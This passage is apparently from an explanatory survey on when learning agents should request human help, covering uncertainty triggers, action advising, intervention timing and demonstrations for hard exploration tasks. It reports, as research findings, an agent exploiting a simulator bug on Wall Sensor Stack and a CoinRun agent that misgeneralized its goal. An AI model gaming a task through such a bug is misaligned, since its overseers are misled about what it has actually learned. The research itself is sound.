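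1. The student makes the best plan it can with its current model and reports U_A.
2. The teacher gives a *trace*, meaning a demonstration from the same starting state, only if U_A < V_T − ((k−1)/k)ε.
3. The student updates its model with any trace it receives.
4. The student then acts, treating each "I don't know" as a route to the highest reward, and learns from the results.

Here ε is the shortfall the teacher will tolerate. The number k, which must be at least 2, sets how accurate the student's value estimates have to become, namely within ε/k. If V_T = 10, ε = 2 and k = 2, the estimates have to become accurate to within 1, and the teacher steps in when the student predicts less than 10 − ½ × 2 = 9. Four cases show how the rule works:

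| Student predicts | Student would earn | Trace? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes | The model has ruled out something the teacher can do |
| 12 | 3 | No | The student's own failure will correct the model |
| 9.5 | 9 | No | The student is already within 2 of the teacher |
| 8.5 | 9.5 | Yes | The teacher cannot see the actual return |

In the last case the student is already good enough, but it still learns something from the trace. Its best plan is worth 8.5 under its model, so the teacher's method must be worth 8.5 or less under that model. The method actually earns 10, so the model is wrong somewhere along the teacher's route.

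The teacher has to look at the student's predictions because the student's score alone can be misleading. Suppose an action works if any one of several conditions holds, and the student predicts success until it sees a failure. The student may score badly while it finds the exceptions. A teacher who reacted to the low score would demonstrate successes, which the student already predicts. The useful evidence comes from failures, which the student is already collecting by itself.

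Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of traces grows at most polynomially with the number of *pessimistic* mistakes, which are errors that make some policy look more than ε/k worse than it is. Optimistic errors take up the student's time but require no traces.

#### Why preconditions need a teacher and probabilities do not

Walsh and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulated blocks world, where the student had to stack blocks. The student had to learn each action's preconditions, the three or four facts that must all be true before the action can work. For example, it can put a block down only if it is holding that block and the target is clear. It also had to learn how often each action works when its preconditions hold, which was 80% of the time for reliable versions and 20% for unreliable ones.

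Preconditions joined by "and" raise the same difficulty as the lock with 20 switches. Suppose an action might require any combination of 20 facts, which again gives about a million possible sets. The student tries the action when 12 of the facts are true. If it fails, the student can rule out only the 4,096 sets drawn entirely from those 12 facts, since the action would have worked under any of them. If it succeeds, those 4,096 sets are the only ones left. The student learns far more from a success than from a failure, but may rarely succeed when acting alone.

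A mistake-bound learner can start by assuming that the action requires all 20 facts. Each unexpected success shows that at least one of them isn't required, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. But under this assumption it predicts failure almost everywhere, so it won't try the action unless someone demonstrates it.

Probabilities are easier to estimate because successful and failed attempts are both informative. After 100 attempts at an action that works 80% of the time, the standard error of the estimate is 4 percentage points. Until the student has made enough attempts, it can output "I don't know" and keep experimenting.

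Walsh and colleagues compared three students over 30 trials, with a teacher that used unreliable actions half the time. The KWIK student always predicted a high return, so it never received a trace and spent exponential time searching for the preconditions. The mistake-bound student learned the preconditions from its first trace but needed more traces over several episodes to learn the probabilities. The combined student generally needed one trace for the preconditions and then learned the probabilities by itself, faster than the mistake-bound student did. It received an extra trace only twice, when unlucky samples made its value estimate too low.

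In another game, the teacher knew the best way to hunt a monster but ignored berries that were also worth points. The combined student discovered the berries by itself. It found no good way to hunt, though, and the resulting drop in its predicted return triggered a request for the teacher's help. It learned to do both, so it outperformed the teacher. The mistake-bound student learned to hunt but rarely picked berries.

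These are small problems in which the teacher knows V_T and the theory guarantees the accuracy of the student's estimates, a guarantee that doesn't extend to a neural critic. Walsh and colleagues also describe a version in which the teacher estimates the student's return by watching it for several episodes. This version requires k to be at least 4, so with V_T = 10 and ε = 2 the teacher would step in below 8.5. The student must also wait through the observation period for each trace.

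The rule also assumes that the agent's failures do little harm, so it doesn't request help when the agent is overconfident. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a road or in a helicopter, an agent that predicts a return of 12 and earns 3 is the one that most needs someone to stop it.

### Features the agent never learned to notice

An agent may also be confident because it has learned the wrong goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall.

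The agent could ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels. Trinh and colleagues tried five triggers based on how sure the agent was of its next action. All five worked better than no help. But the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin, and mostly asked after it had reached the wall. Asking at random times worked significantly better than these triggers, probably because some of the requests came before the agent had passed the coin.

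To find out why, they trained two more triggers directly on the test levels, which would not normally be possible. One used the game image and produced requests for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the agent's internal features and produced requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and these tended to come near ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. During training, running right had been enough to earn the reward.

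These triggers used a single policy's uncertainty. Triggers based on disagreement among copies of the policy might have behaved somewhat differently, but training on the same levels would have tended to make the copies ignore the coin too.

### A trigger learned from a person's corrections

One way to catch confident mistakes is to train the trigger on differences between the agent's actions and an expert's. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does this with a network that scores each action the agent proposes. Training moves the score towards −1 for the expert's actions, and towards +1 for the agent's current actions in the same states if they differ from the expert's by more than a tolerance. Another training term spreads high scores back to earlier states, so the request can come before the mistake.

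The expert watches the first two runs and takes over when necessary, which provides the initial data. After that, the agent asks for help when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on states from its own driving. As it learns to match the expert, the scores fall and it asks less often.

Cai and colleagues show why this is needed with a simulated driving run in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. The human supervisor thought a takeover was necessary, but the agent's uncertainty did not predict the danger, perhaps because the copies all recommended carrying on as before, which would have kept their variance low. On a later curve, uncertainty triggered a request for help although the agent was driving correctly. The learned trigger matched the supervisor's judgement in both places.

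These moments were hand-picked, but the overall results agree with them. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism produced a policy that completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 60% for EnsembleDAgger. The expert completed 84%. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency, and the success rate was also about 40% higher in relative terms. Without the term that spreads scores to earlier states, success fell to 57%, so much of the benefit seems to come from asking the expert for help early enough.

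The agent in this study never receives a reward and learns only by copying. The experiment therefore tests whether the trigger leads to corrections at good moments, not whether it would help an agent find a reward it has never reached. In a task with rewards, this trigger might even hinder learning, because it would treat an action better than the expert's as a mistake. Apart from the illustrated drives, the experts were neural networks that the method assumes to be correct, and real people would be less consistent.

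### Where uncertainty is a good guide

Uncertainty is still a sensible trigger when the main danger is an unfamiliar state, especially if a mistake would be irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models this case by giving each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplying these probabilities over the whole run. Small risks therefore compound, much as copying errors do. The aim is for the agent to do nearly as well as its mentor over a long run while the rate of requests falls towards zero.

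In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone if the current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. This trigger depends on the distance between states rather than the agent's confidence, so even an overconfident agent would ask in an unfamiliar state. However, it needs a good measure of distance. If the measure compared CoinRun screens pixel by pixel, moving the coin would barely change the distance, and the agent might not ask.

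A different improvement is to measure uncertainty about the result of an action instead of the action itself. There are many good ways to pick up a cup, so copies of a policy may disagree about the grip even though every grip would work. In *uncertainty-aware policy steering*, which Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) introduced in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, such disagreement does not cause a request:

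1. The robot's policy proposes ten possible action sequences.
2. A world model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the results in words, such as "the cup is in the left bin".
3. The vision-language model estimates how well each description fits the user's instruction. It also has a "none of the above" option.
4. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated threshold.
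5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and later trains on the correction.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that adjusts for a model's overconfidence by using examples with known answers. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 such examples. For each one, they found the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option and subtracted it from one to get a score. To include all the correct options at least 85% of the time, the method uses the 69th-lowest score as its cut-off. The 85% guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the examples and that the predicted results and their descriptions are accurate.

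They also ask the model to list what the user might mean before it judges the options. Suppose the user says to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. If the model judges the proposals directly, it strongly favours the right. Once it has considered that the user may be left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above", which allows for the left-hand hole that the robot's proposals omitted.

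When people used Yuan and colleagues' method on a task of placing a cup in one of two bins, they had to control the robot for 6% of each run on average, compared with 10% when they chose when to step in and 16% with EnsembleDAgger. On a harder insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question to the user as one step of control, which favours their method if answering takes longer. Even so, the large gap between their method and EnsembleDAgger on the insertion task suggests that many of EnsembleDAgger's requests concerned differences that did not affect the result.

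This measure also distinguishes cases where the agent doesn't know what the user wants, which a short answer can settle, from cases where it can't do what the user wants, which require a demonstration or takeover. It still cannot detect a failure when the world model wrongly predicts success.

None of these measures estimates whether the person will be able to help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used past missions to train a trigger that predicts this, along with how much progress the robot would make by itself. They tested it with 20 people who supervised a four-legged robot as it mapped an outdoor site. The learned trigger sent fewer alerts than a rule that sent one whenever the robot got stuck or stopped covering new ground (10.7 per session instead of 17.0), and a larger share of its alerts led to progress (63% instead of 47%). The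 robot also covered about 14% more ground. The study with people did not include an uncertainty trigger, so it doesn't show whether the learned trigger works better than one.

### What disagreement can measure

If several copies estimate the value of an action, their average squared error is the variance between them plus the squared error of their mean. A trigger based on disagreement measures only the variance, so it can miss an error in the mean.

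Suppose an action's true value is 8, and three copies estimate it at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The variance is about 0.007, while the squared error of the mean is 49. The estimates are badly wrong but hardly differ, so there is little to trigger a request. Training more copies would measure the variance more precisely but would not reduce the shared error.

In principle, an uncertainty trigger can detect errors that occur when the data doesn't determine the answer and the copies give different ones. It can therefore flag many unfamiliar states, as well as actions the agent has tried too few times to judge. With a measure like that of Yuan and colleagues, it can also flag instructions with more than one reasonable meaning.

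The trigger cannot detect an error that every copy shares. Examples include a good action that all the copies rate as worthless, a coin that none of them represents, and the blocked socket, which looks open in the image every copy receives. Neural networks may be especially prone to ruling out good actions, since repeated failures with similar actions can lower the estimate for one the agent has never tried. The coding agent that gave up on the bottom drawer in Kang and colleagues' study made a similar mistake.

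Catching an error that all the copies share requires information from outside the agent. In CoinRun, an observer who sees the whole screen can point out the coin. When the agent has wrongly ruled out an action, the comparison used by Walsh and colleagues is an easy check if someone can estimate what a competent person would earn. If people regularly earn 8 from a state where the agent's critic predicts 1, that is a good reason to give a demonstration, even if the copies agree closely.

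## Giving help early or when progress stalls

An agent with an uncertainty trigger asks for help at single moments. In a task with sparse reward, help at a few moments may never produce a success, because the agent still has to act correctly between them. How long the help lasts can therefore matter as much as when it starts.

### Twenty right choices in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random finishes about one run in a million. If a teacher gives the right action on half the steps, picked at random, and the agent guesses on the rest, it is right at each step with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its chance of finishing a run is then 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3% (one run in 315).

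Most of those runs end quickly, after four steps on average, two of them advised. The first success therefore takes about 630 advised steps, while one continuous demonstration requires 20. The extra steps are needed because the advice has gaps. If the teacher advised 90% of the steps, the agent would finish 36% of its runs, and the first success would take about 32 advised steps.

The timing of advice also matters. If the teacher covers only the first ten steps, the agent has to guess the other ten and finishes one run in 1,024, so the first success takes about 10,000 advised steps. If the teacher covers only the last ten, the agent reaches the halfway point once in 1,024 runs and needs just ten advised steps from there. That is half as many as a demonstration requires, but the agent takes about 2,000 steps of its own to reach the halfway point. This extra exploration is worthwhile in a simulator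 but usually not on a physical robot.

These figures assume that the agent learns nothing before its first success, which is roughly true when every failed run earns zero reward. They also assume that it forgets each piece of advice after using it. An agent that remembered the right action for each step would need at most 20 suggestions.

### Advice under a fixed budget

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compares several ways for a student program to use a limited number of suggestions from a teacher program. With *early* advice, the student asks at every step until it has used all the suggestions. With *random* advice, it asks at each step with probability one half, so the suggestions last about twice as many steps. The two methods therefore differ more in whether the advice is continuous than in when it is given.

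In the other three methods, the student asks for advice more often when some measurement is high. The first uses the student's uncertainty about its best action. The second uses the novelty of the state, which the student measures by training one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the predictor trains on them. The third, Ilhan and colleagues' own method, *advice novelty*, trains the predictor only on states in which the student has received advice, so a state stays novel until the teacher has helped with it.

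Their first test was GridWorld, a small maze with pits in which the student has 50 moves to reach the goal and a random action replaces one move in ten. Training lasted 100,000 steps. With a budget of 5,000 suggestions, random advice did no better than no advice. This fits the 20-step calculation, since the student rarely followed the teacher long enough to make progress. Every other method worked reasonably well. With 50,000 suggestions, early advice did badly because the student spent half its training carrying out the teacher's actions and collected too little experience of its own policy. Random advice helped a little, and the three methods based on measurements held up better because they did not use the whole budget.

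In another version, the teacher became available only after 25,000 steps. By then the student had settled on a poor policy and most states were familiar to it, so the methods based on uncertainty and state novelty did not benefit from the teacher. The method based on advice novelty still worked, since the student had not yet received any advice.

The second test used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 1.5 million training steps. These are the final scores with a budget of 50,000 suggestions, about 3% of the steps:

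| Game | Teacher | No advice | Early | Random | Uncertainty | State novelty | Advice novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 29.3 | 11.3 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Breakout | 81.2 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 97.2 |
| Freeway | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Seaquest | 146.6 | 5.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Space Invaders | 146.1 | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.7 | 129.2 | 127.7 | 126.1 |

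Unbroken early advice clearly beat random advice in Asterix, where the player collects treasure while dodging a stream of enemies. In Breakout the order reversed, and advice based on uncertainty or novelty beat early advice by a wide margin. Ilhan and colleagues suggest that this is because the ball travels by itself after the paddle hits it, so much of the early advice covers moments of waiting, when the student would learn more from varied moves of its own. The choice of method made little difference in Freeway and Space Invaders.

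Averaged over the five games, advice novelty scored 20% higher than early advice, state novelty 17%, uncertainty 10% and random advice 6%. More than half of advice novelty's 20% gain came from Breakout. Advice novelty, state novelty and uncertainty needed thresholds, which Ilhan and colleagues tuned separately for each game. Early advice needs no tuning, which is useful for someone with a single real task who may have no chance to tune a threshold.

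When Ilhan and colleagues raised the budget for early advice to 250,000 suggestions, the student's average score over all of training fell by 3% in Breakout and by 16 to 28% in the other four games. Final scores fell less, so the larger budget mainly slowed learning.

### Remembering advice

*Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers two reasons why early advice works well when the budget is small. Early rewards give the critic steadier targets while its estimates are changing quickly, and a student that follows the teacher without a break is more likely to reach states deep in the task.

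The method in that paper also lets the student reuse the teacher's advice. A second network learns to imitate the advice, and the student follows its output when the current state is probably similar to one the teacher has already advised on. To check this, the student runs the network several times with different parts switched off at random and tests whether the outputs agree. This improved learning in three Atari games, even though the student still received all the teacher's advice at the start.

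A follow-up paper, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), also used the copy of the teacher to decide when to ask for advice. The student asks only where the copy's predictions are uncertain, which avoids asking for the same advice twice, and it updates its uncertainty threshold automatically as the copy improves. Across five Atari games, this method matched or surpassed the closest competing methods.

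Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve on the existing way of reusing advice. Their student asked for advice when it was uncertain about its own value estimates, and reused old advice when the copy was confident. They ran each method ten times on five Atari games and were surprised to find that the new method did not outperform the existing one. A more elaborate trigger may therefore add little once a student remembers its advice.

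All these teachers were programs that could answer at any step. A person who took two seconds over each suggestion would need about 28 hours to give 50,000 of them, and would have to reassess the situation each time. It makes more sense to ask human teachers for longer stretches of guidance than for single suggestions.

### Asking for a route or a whole run

In *Exploration from Demonstration for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz had an agent choose two states and ask a person only for a route between them. The starting point was a state from the current run that was about as familiar to the agent as the average state. The destination was a state that the agent had rarely visited or whose value it predicted badly.

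The method measures familiarity using *leverage*, a quantity from regression analysis. If x is a row of numbers describing a state and action, and X is a table with one such row for every step so far, the leverage is h = x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ. In the simplest case, where each state–action pair has its own entry in the row, h is 1/N after N visits. The threshold of 0.5 would then pick out pairs that the agent has tried no more than once or twice. After each request, the agent practises alone for a fixed 500 to 5,000 steps, depending on the size of the task, to avoid asking the person too often.

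They tested this on Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic to reach the top of the screen. Two people gave 5 to 30 demonstrations each time, taking no more than 15 minutes. The first requests were for routes to nearby rows, and later ones were for rows further up. On larger boards, this approach worked better than demonstrations from start to goal, which were hard to give and covered little of the board.

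The routes did not have to be good to help the agent explore, because even a clumsy route can lead somewhere new. On the smallest board, the agent needed about 2,560 episodes to reach the best policy with five routes from a perfect simulated teacher, and 6,570 without help. When the teacher acted at random 30% of the time, the agent needed 2,648 episodes, hardly more than with perfect routes. At 50%, it needed 5,102.

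Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, went further and had the agent ask for complete runs. After each rollout, their method, EARLY, calculates how wrong the critic was along the way. At step t, the error is

δₜ = rₜ + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ),

where r is the reward and Q is the critic's value for an action a in a state s. The average size of δ over the rollout serves as the agent's uncertainty. If the latest rollout ranks high enough among the last 20, the agent looks for the most uncertain of them and asks the person for a demonstration from the same starting position.

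The experiments compared EARLY with a method that asks for help from isolated states and one that uses demonstrations collected before training. Each method had 60 demonstrations or an equal number of human-controlled steps. On the easiest of three simulated navigation tasks, with a path planner as the teacher, EARLY reached expert performance after about 40,000 steps. The method using isolated requests took 80,000 steps, and the one using advance demonstrations took 97,000. On the two harder tasks, only EARLY reached expert performance.

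Hou and colleagues then had 18 people provide the help with a joystick on the easiest task. EARLY again learned fastest. It took less than half as much of people's time as advance demonstrations and 28% as much as isolated requests. For isolated requests, the program had to replay the moments before each handover to give people context. People rated EARLY's mental demand at 4.6, compared with 8.3 for isolated requests and 9.1 for choosing demonstrations themselves.

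The comparison with advance demonstrations is not entirely fair, since that method used a different learning algorithm. Hou and colleagues explain the results for isolated requests by how the agent used its help, which was mostly to get out of places where it was stuck and rarely to avoid them. A full run starts before the mistake, so it shows how to avoid it. This method assumes that someone can place the agent at any starting position it requests, which is easy in a simulated maze and harder with a car.

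### When people step in by themselves

A person watching the agent can help without waiting for a request. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight participants each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. Participants tended to take over after a period when the robot got no closer to success.

They describe this with a rule for the probability that a person takes over at step t:

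- α, if V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ
- β, otherwise

Here V is the value of a state according to a well-trained reference policy, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is now the smallest rise in value that counts as progress. People are more likely to step in (α is larger than β) if the value of the robot's state has barely risen, or has fallen, over the last k steps.

Suppose success is worth 1 and γ is 0.99. A state 50 steps from the goal is worth 0.605, and a state 40 steps away is worth 0.669. A robot that covers those ten steps gains 0.064 in value. If it circles for ten steps instead, it gains nothing, so with δ at 0.02 the rule would predict a takeover even if no single movement looked bad.

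On Teegavarapu and colleagues' held-out data, the stalled-progress rule flagged 61% of the steps on which people were intervening, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. The corresponding figures were 45% and 11% for a rule based on bad single actions, and 8% on both measures for random guessing. Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, but it leaves most of the timing of people's interventions unexplained. The participants were also supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the results may partly reflect the study's protocol.

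The corrections were erratic. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. The person's action left the robot about 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from success than it began. Some of this may be due to the controls, which could move the hand and gripper but not rotate the wrist. The reference policy may also undervalue methods that differ from its own. Still, the participants were used to operating robots, and novices would probably do no better. The paper's training method, Q-OIL, therefore rewards the agent for exploring near a correction without requiring it to copy the correction closely.

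An agent could use the progress rule to decide when to request help, but it would have to replace V with something it can measure. Its own critic is a bad choice at first. Before the first success, the critic assigns every state about the same value, so the agent always appears to have stalled. Constant requests for help are reasonable at that point and amount to early advice. Later, the critic may show progress where there is none. A physical measure is safer if the task has one, such as the depth of the peg in the socket or the number of stages completed.

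### Letting the robot fail

People's instinct to step in whenever a robot gets stuck may not be best for its learning. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained two types of robot arm on eight tasks, including hanging a decorative knot on a hook and inserting a USB plug. They found that stepping in too often, for example after every minor mistake, slowed training and left the policy reliant on help. They gave their operators this procedure:

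1. For the first three to five episodes, control the robot throughout and complete the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, do not rescue it. Let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same place, step in earlier in the next episode, at the point where the deviation begins.
4. If it fails five episodes in a row, demonstrate the whole task again in the next one.

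This is in addition to 20 demonstrations that the operator records before training starts.

Letting the robot fail may help the critic. Suppose that whenever the arm wanders off, a person brings it back and finishes the task within ten steps. In the recorded runs, the stray position is then always followed by success. With γ at 0.99, the critic would value that position at about 90% of the full reward, although the robot may be unable to recover from it alone. A few failed runs add data on what happens without a rescue. Step 3 of the procedure then places the help before the mistake, much as a full run does in the method of Hou and colleagues.

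Zhao and colleagues kept each robot's hand inside a bounded space, so most failures only wasted time. The second step would be reckless on a road or near people. They also had operators follow the same procedure with every training method they compared, and they admit that nobody can follow it strictly. The procedure is therefore a record of what worked in one laboratory, and they did not measure how much each step contributes.

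### Predicting whether help will work

When a robot stalls, a person may not be able to help. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed a trigger for a four-legged robot that uses its recent movements and a map of its surroundings to predict both how well it will progress alone and how much it would benefit from help. Through training on 134 simulated missions, the trigger also learned when an alert is worthwhile over the rest of the mission. In practice, it sent most of its alerts when the robot was unlikely to progress alone, and it sent more when help looked useful.

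In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the trigger with a simpler rule that sent an alert when predicted solo progress was low and predicted benefit was high. The learned trigger increased the ground covered by about 6% over the rule, under both novice and expert supervision, so the two predictions already provide most of the information it needs. They also replayed 40 situations twice, once with help and once without. The robot covered 7.7 square metres more with help, which suggests that the alerts didn't just come when it was about to recover anyway.

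The 20 people who supervised the physical robot also had to check the objects it detected. They rated their workload at 39 with the learned trigger, 44 with fixed rules for detecting a stuck or unproductive robot, and 52 with no alerts. Alerts thus made supervision easier, even though each one interrupted the supervisor.

The robot in this study was mapping terrain and did not learn from the help it received. An alert counted as successful if the robot covered more ground soon afterwards. In training, the aim is for the agent to need less help later. The two aims can conflict because the quickest way to get a robot moving is often to steer it around an obstacle it would be better off learning to handle.

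### Dividing up a fixed budget

Suppose a person has two hours for a robot task in which a full run takes about a minute, including the reset. The results above suggest a schedule along these lines, with numbers to adjust for the task:

1. Spend the first 25 minutes on about 20 complete demonstrations from varied starting positions, then guide the robot through its first three to five training runs.
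2. Leave the robot alone for a block of 20 rollouts, stepping in only for safety. Record how many succeed and how far the others get.
3. If the robot is getting further than in the previous block, run another block without help. If it has stalled, give one or two full runs from the starting position where it does worst.
4. If it goes wrong twice at the same place, take over just before that place in the next run. After five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.
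5. Keep about 30 minutes in reserve until the robot's performance has levelled off, and use them on the failures that remain.

The plan has to include the reserve because a robot that has settled on a poor method may no longer ask for help, as happened in GridWorld when the teacher arrived late. In a block of 20 attempts, a robot that succeeds half the time will usually succeed 6 to 14 times, so how far it gets through the task is a steadier measure than the number of successes. If the robot cannot reset itself, the time a person spends resetting it counts toward the same two hours.

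Help is coming too early if the robot would often have recovered without it. To check, the person can hold back every fifth time they want to step in, and see whether the robot recovers. If it does most of the time, they should wait longer before helping.

When help comes too late, the robot keeps getting stuck in the same place, and the person spends most of their time getting it out. The robot may become good at escaping without learning to avoid getting stuck. The remedy is for the person to help the robot earlier, before it first goes wrong.

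Helping too often is harder to notice because the assisted runs look good. Zhao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the robot completes it without assistance. The clearest warning is the gap between assisted and unassisted success. If the robot succeeds in 90% of assisted runs and 20% of unassisted ones, and the unassisted rate has not changed for several blocks, the person should step back and let it practise.

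## Choosing which rare and complex situations to demonstrate

Once a robot's performance has levelled off, a person with half an hour left to help has to choose which of the remaining failures to work on. The likely benefit of a demonstration depends on how often the situation arises, how unlikely the agent is to succeed in it by chance, how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are, and how good the person is at it. The strangest situation isn't always the best choice, because the agent may be able to learn it alone or may hardly ever encounter it.

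### One cracked socket in 10,000

Suppose one socket in 10,000 has a crack and breaks unless the arm inserts the peg very gently. During 50,000 training episodes, the robot will encounter about five cracked sockets. If it handles each one correctly by chance 1% of the time, it can expect 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 successes, so it has about a 5% chance of succeeding even once. Collecting 20 successes would take about 20 million episodes.

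Alternatively, a person can crack a socket on purpose and demonstrate the gentle insertion 20 times. At a minute each, that takes 20 minutes.

The person helps by staging the situation, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a cracked socket, and by demonstrating the right movement, so the robot doesn't have to search for it. Sometimes staging is enough. If the robot has a 1% chance of success per run, 300 staged runs have a 95% chance of including at least one success. That many runs are easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would break about 297 sockets. If the chance of success were 50%, a few staged runs would be enough in a simulator or on a physical robot. If it were one in a million, staging alone would hardly help, and most of the benefit would come from the demonstration.

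None of this shows that cracked sockets are worth the trouble. A robot that breaks every one of them still succeeds in up to 99.99% of its runs. For each situation, a rough estimate of what demonstrations would save is

N × (h − a) × c,

where N is the number of times the situation will arise after training, h is the person's success rate, a is the success rate the agent would reach by practising alone, and c is the cost of a failure. With invented figures for a robot that will insert 100,000 pegs, the estimates might look like this:

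| Situation | Times it arises | Agent's success alone | Person's success | Cost of a failure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socket slightly off-centre | 20,000 | 99% | 99% | $1 | $0 |
| Burr on the rim | 100 | 10% | 95% | $5 | $425 |
| Cracked socket that jams the line | 10 | 1% | 90% | $500 | $4,450 |
| Very tight fit | 500 | 40% | 30% | $5 | None |

Rarity affects the estimate in opposite ways. It keeps *a* low because the agent gets little practice, and *N* low because the skill is seldom needed. The cracked socket comes first only because each failure is so expensive. The formula assumes that demonstrations bring the agent to the person's level, but the agent may end up above or below it. The formula is still useful for ranking situations because the costs of different failures often vary by a factor of 100 or more.

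### Long tasks with a different start each time

An agent may never complete a long chain of steps by chance, even when the task is not rare. Language models face the same difficulty with hard mathematics problems. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, built eight tasks with this difficulty in a simulated 3D world. In each task, the agent has to reach a large apple, which ends the episode and is the only reward in most of the tasks.

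| Task | What the agent has to do first | Learned with 100 demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock an object off a tall stand with a stick, then use it to open a door | Yes |
| Drawbridge | Choose the best route across platforms, spending a key at each bridge | Yes |
| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of blocks and find a ramp | Yes |
| Push Blocks | Push the block of the right colour into a recess | Yes |
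| Remember Sensor | Note a colour, walk down a long hallway and bring back a matching block | No |
| Throw Across | Throw one key over a gap and carry another around it | No |
| Wall Sensor | Touch a key to a sensor on the wall | Yes |
| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two objects so that one keeps touching the sensor | Yes, by exploiting a bug |

The agent sees only what is in front of it and chooses among 46 basic actions, such as a small turn or a grasp. An episode can take hundreds of actions. The agent's starting position and the colours or positions of objects change every time, so replaying a recorded sequence of actions would fail.

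Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. Gulcehre and colleagues' agent, R2D3, keeps these in one replay buffer and its own experience in another, and draws training batches from both. Its network has a memory, so it can use observations from earlier in the episode. Gulcehre and colleagues compared R2D3 with the same agent without demonstrations, a version with demonstrations but no memory, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning. The agent without demonstrations never received a positive reward on any task in billions of steps. The other two occasionally reached a reward on Drawbridge and Navigate Cubes but learned neither task.

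R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and beat the average human demonstrator on four. On Wall Sensor Stack, the demonstrators stacked two objects as intended, while the agent found that pressing a key against the sensor in a precise way kept the door open. After Gulcehre and colleagues fixed this bug, the agent learned to stack the objects.

Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents with four different *demo ratios*, the share of each batch that comes from demonstrations. A surprisingly small ratio, 1/256, worked best on four of the six tasks. With 32 recorded sequences in a batch, that is about one demonstrated sequence every eight batches. On Drawbridge and Wall Sensor, all four ratios worked about equally well. The researchers suggest that a larger share may make the agent fit the demonstrations too closely and cope less well with new layouts.

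Such a small share can matter because the demonstrations influence where the agent explores. On Push Blocks, R2D3 began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps. But after 5 billion steps it was already spending its time away from the walls and moving the blocks, though it had not yet learned that the block's colour has to match the sensor. The agent without demonstrations wandered at random.

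Baseball shows the same effect in more detail. After half a billion steps, no agent had earned a reward in 200 test episodes, but those with demonstrations were already picking up the stick and raising it. The agents without demonstrations rarely touched it, and did so less as training went on. After 4 billion steps, three of the five R2D3 agents succeeded in almost every episode, while the other two were stuck at knocking the object off its stand. Records like this are useful for choosing what to demonstrate next. For those two agents, the obvious candidate is short demonstrations that begin with the stick already in hand, though Gulcehre and colleagues did not try this.

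The two failures had different causes. On Throw Across, only 54% of human attempts succeeded. When Gulcehre and colleagues added 30 more demonstrations, every training run solved the task. More or better examples were therefore enough, although the experiment doesn't separate quantity from quality. On Remember Sensor, the agent's memory may have been the obstacle, so more demonstrations might have done little. Shortening the episodes and giving the network information from earlier in the run let the agent succeed occasionally.

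### Tasks that no longer need demonstrations

Three years later, *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) tested an agent on the eight tasks without human data. The agent learns to predict compact summaries of what it will see over the next several steps, and receives a novelty bonus when its predictions are poor. Any bonus below the running average counts as zero, so the agent concentrates on what it currently predicts worst.

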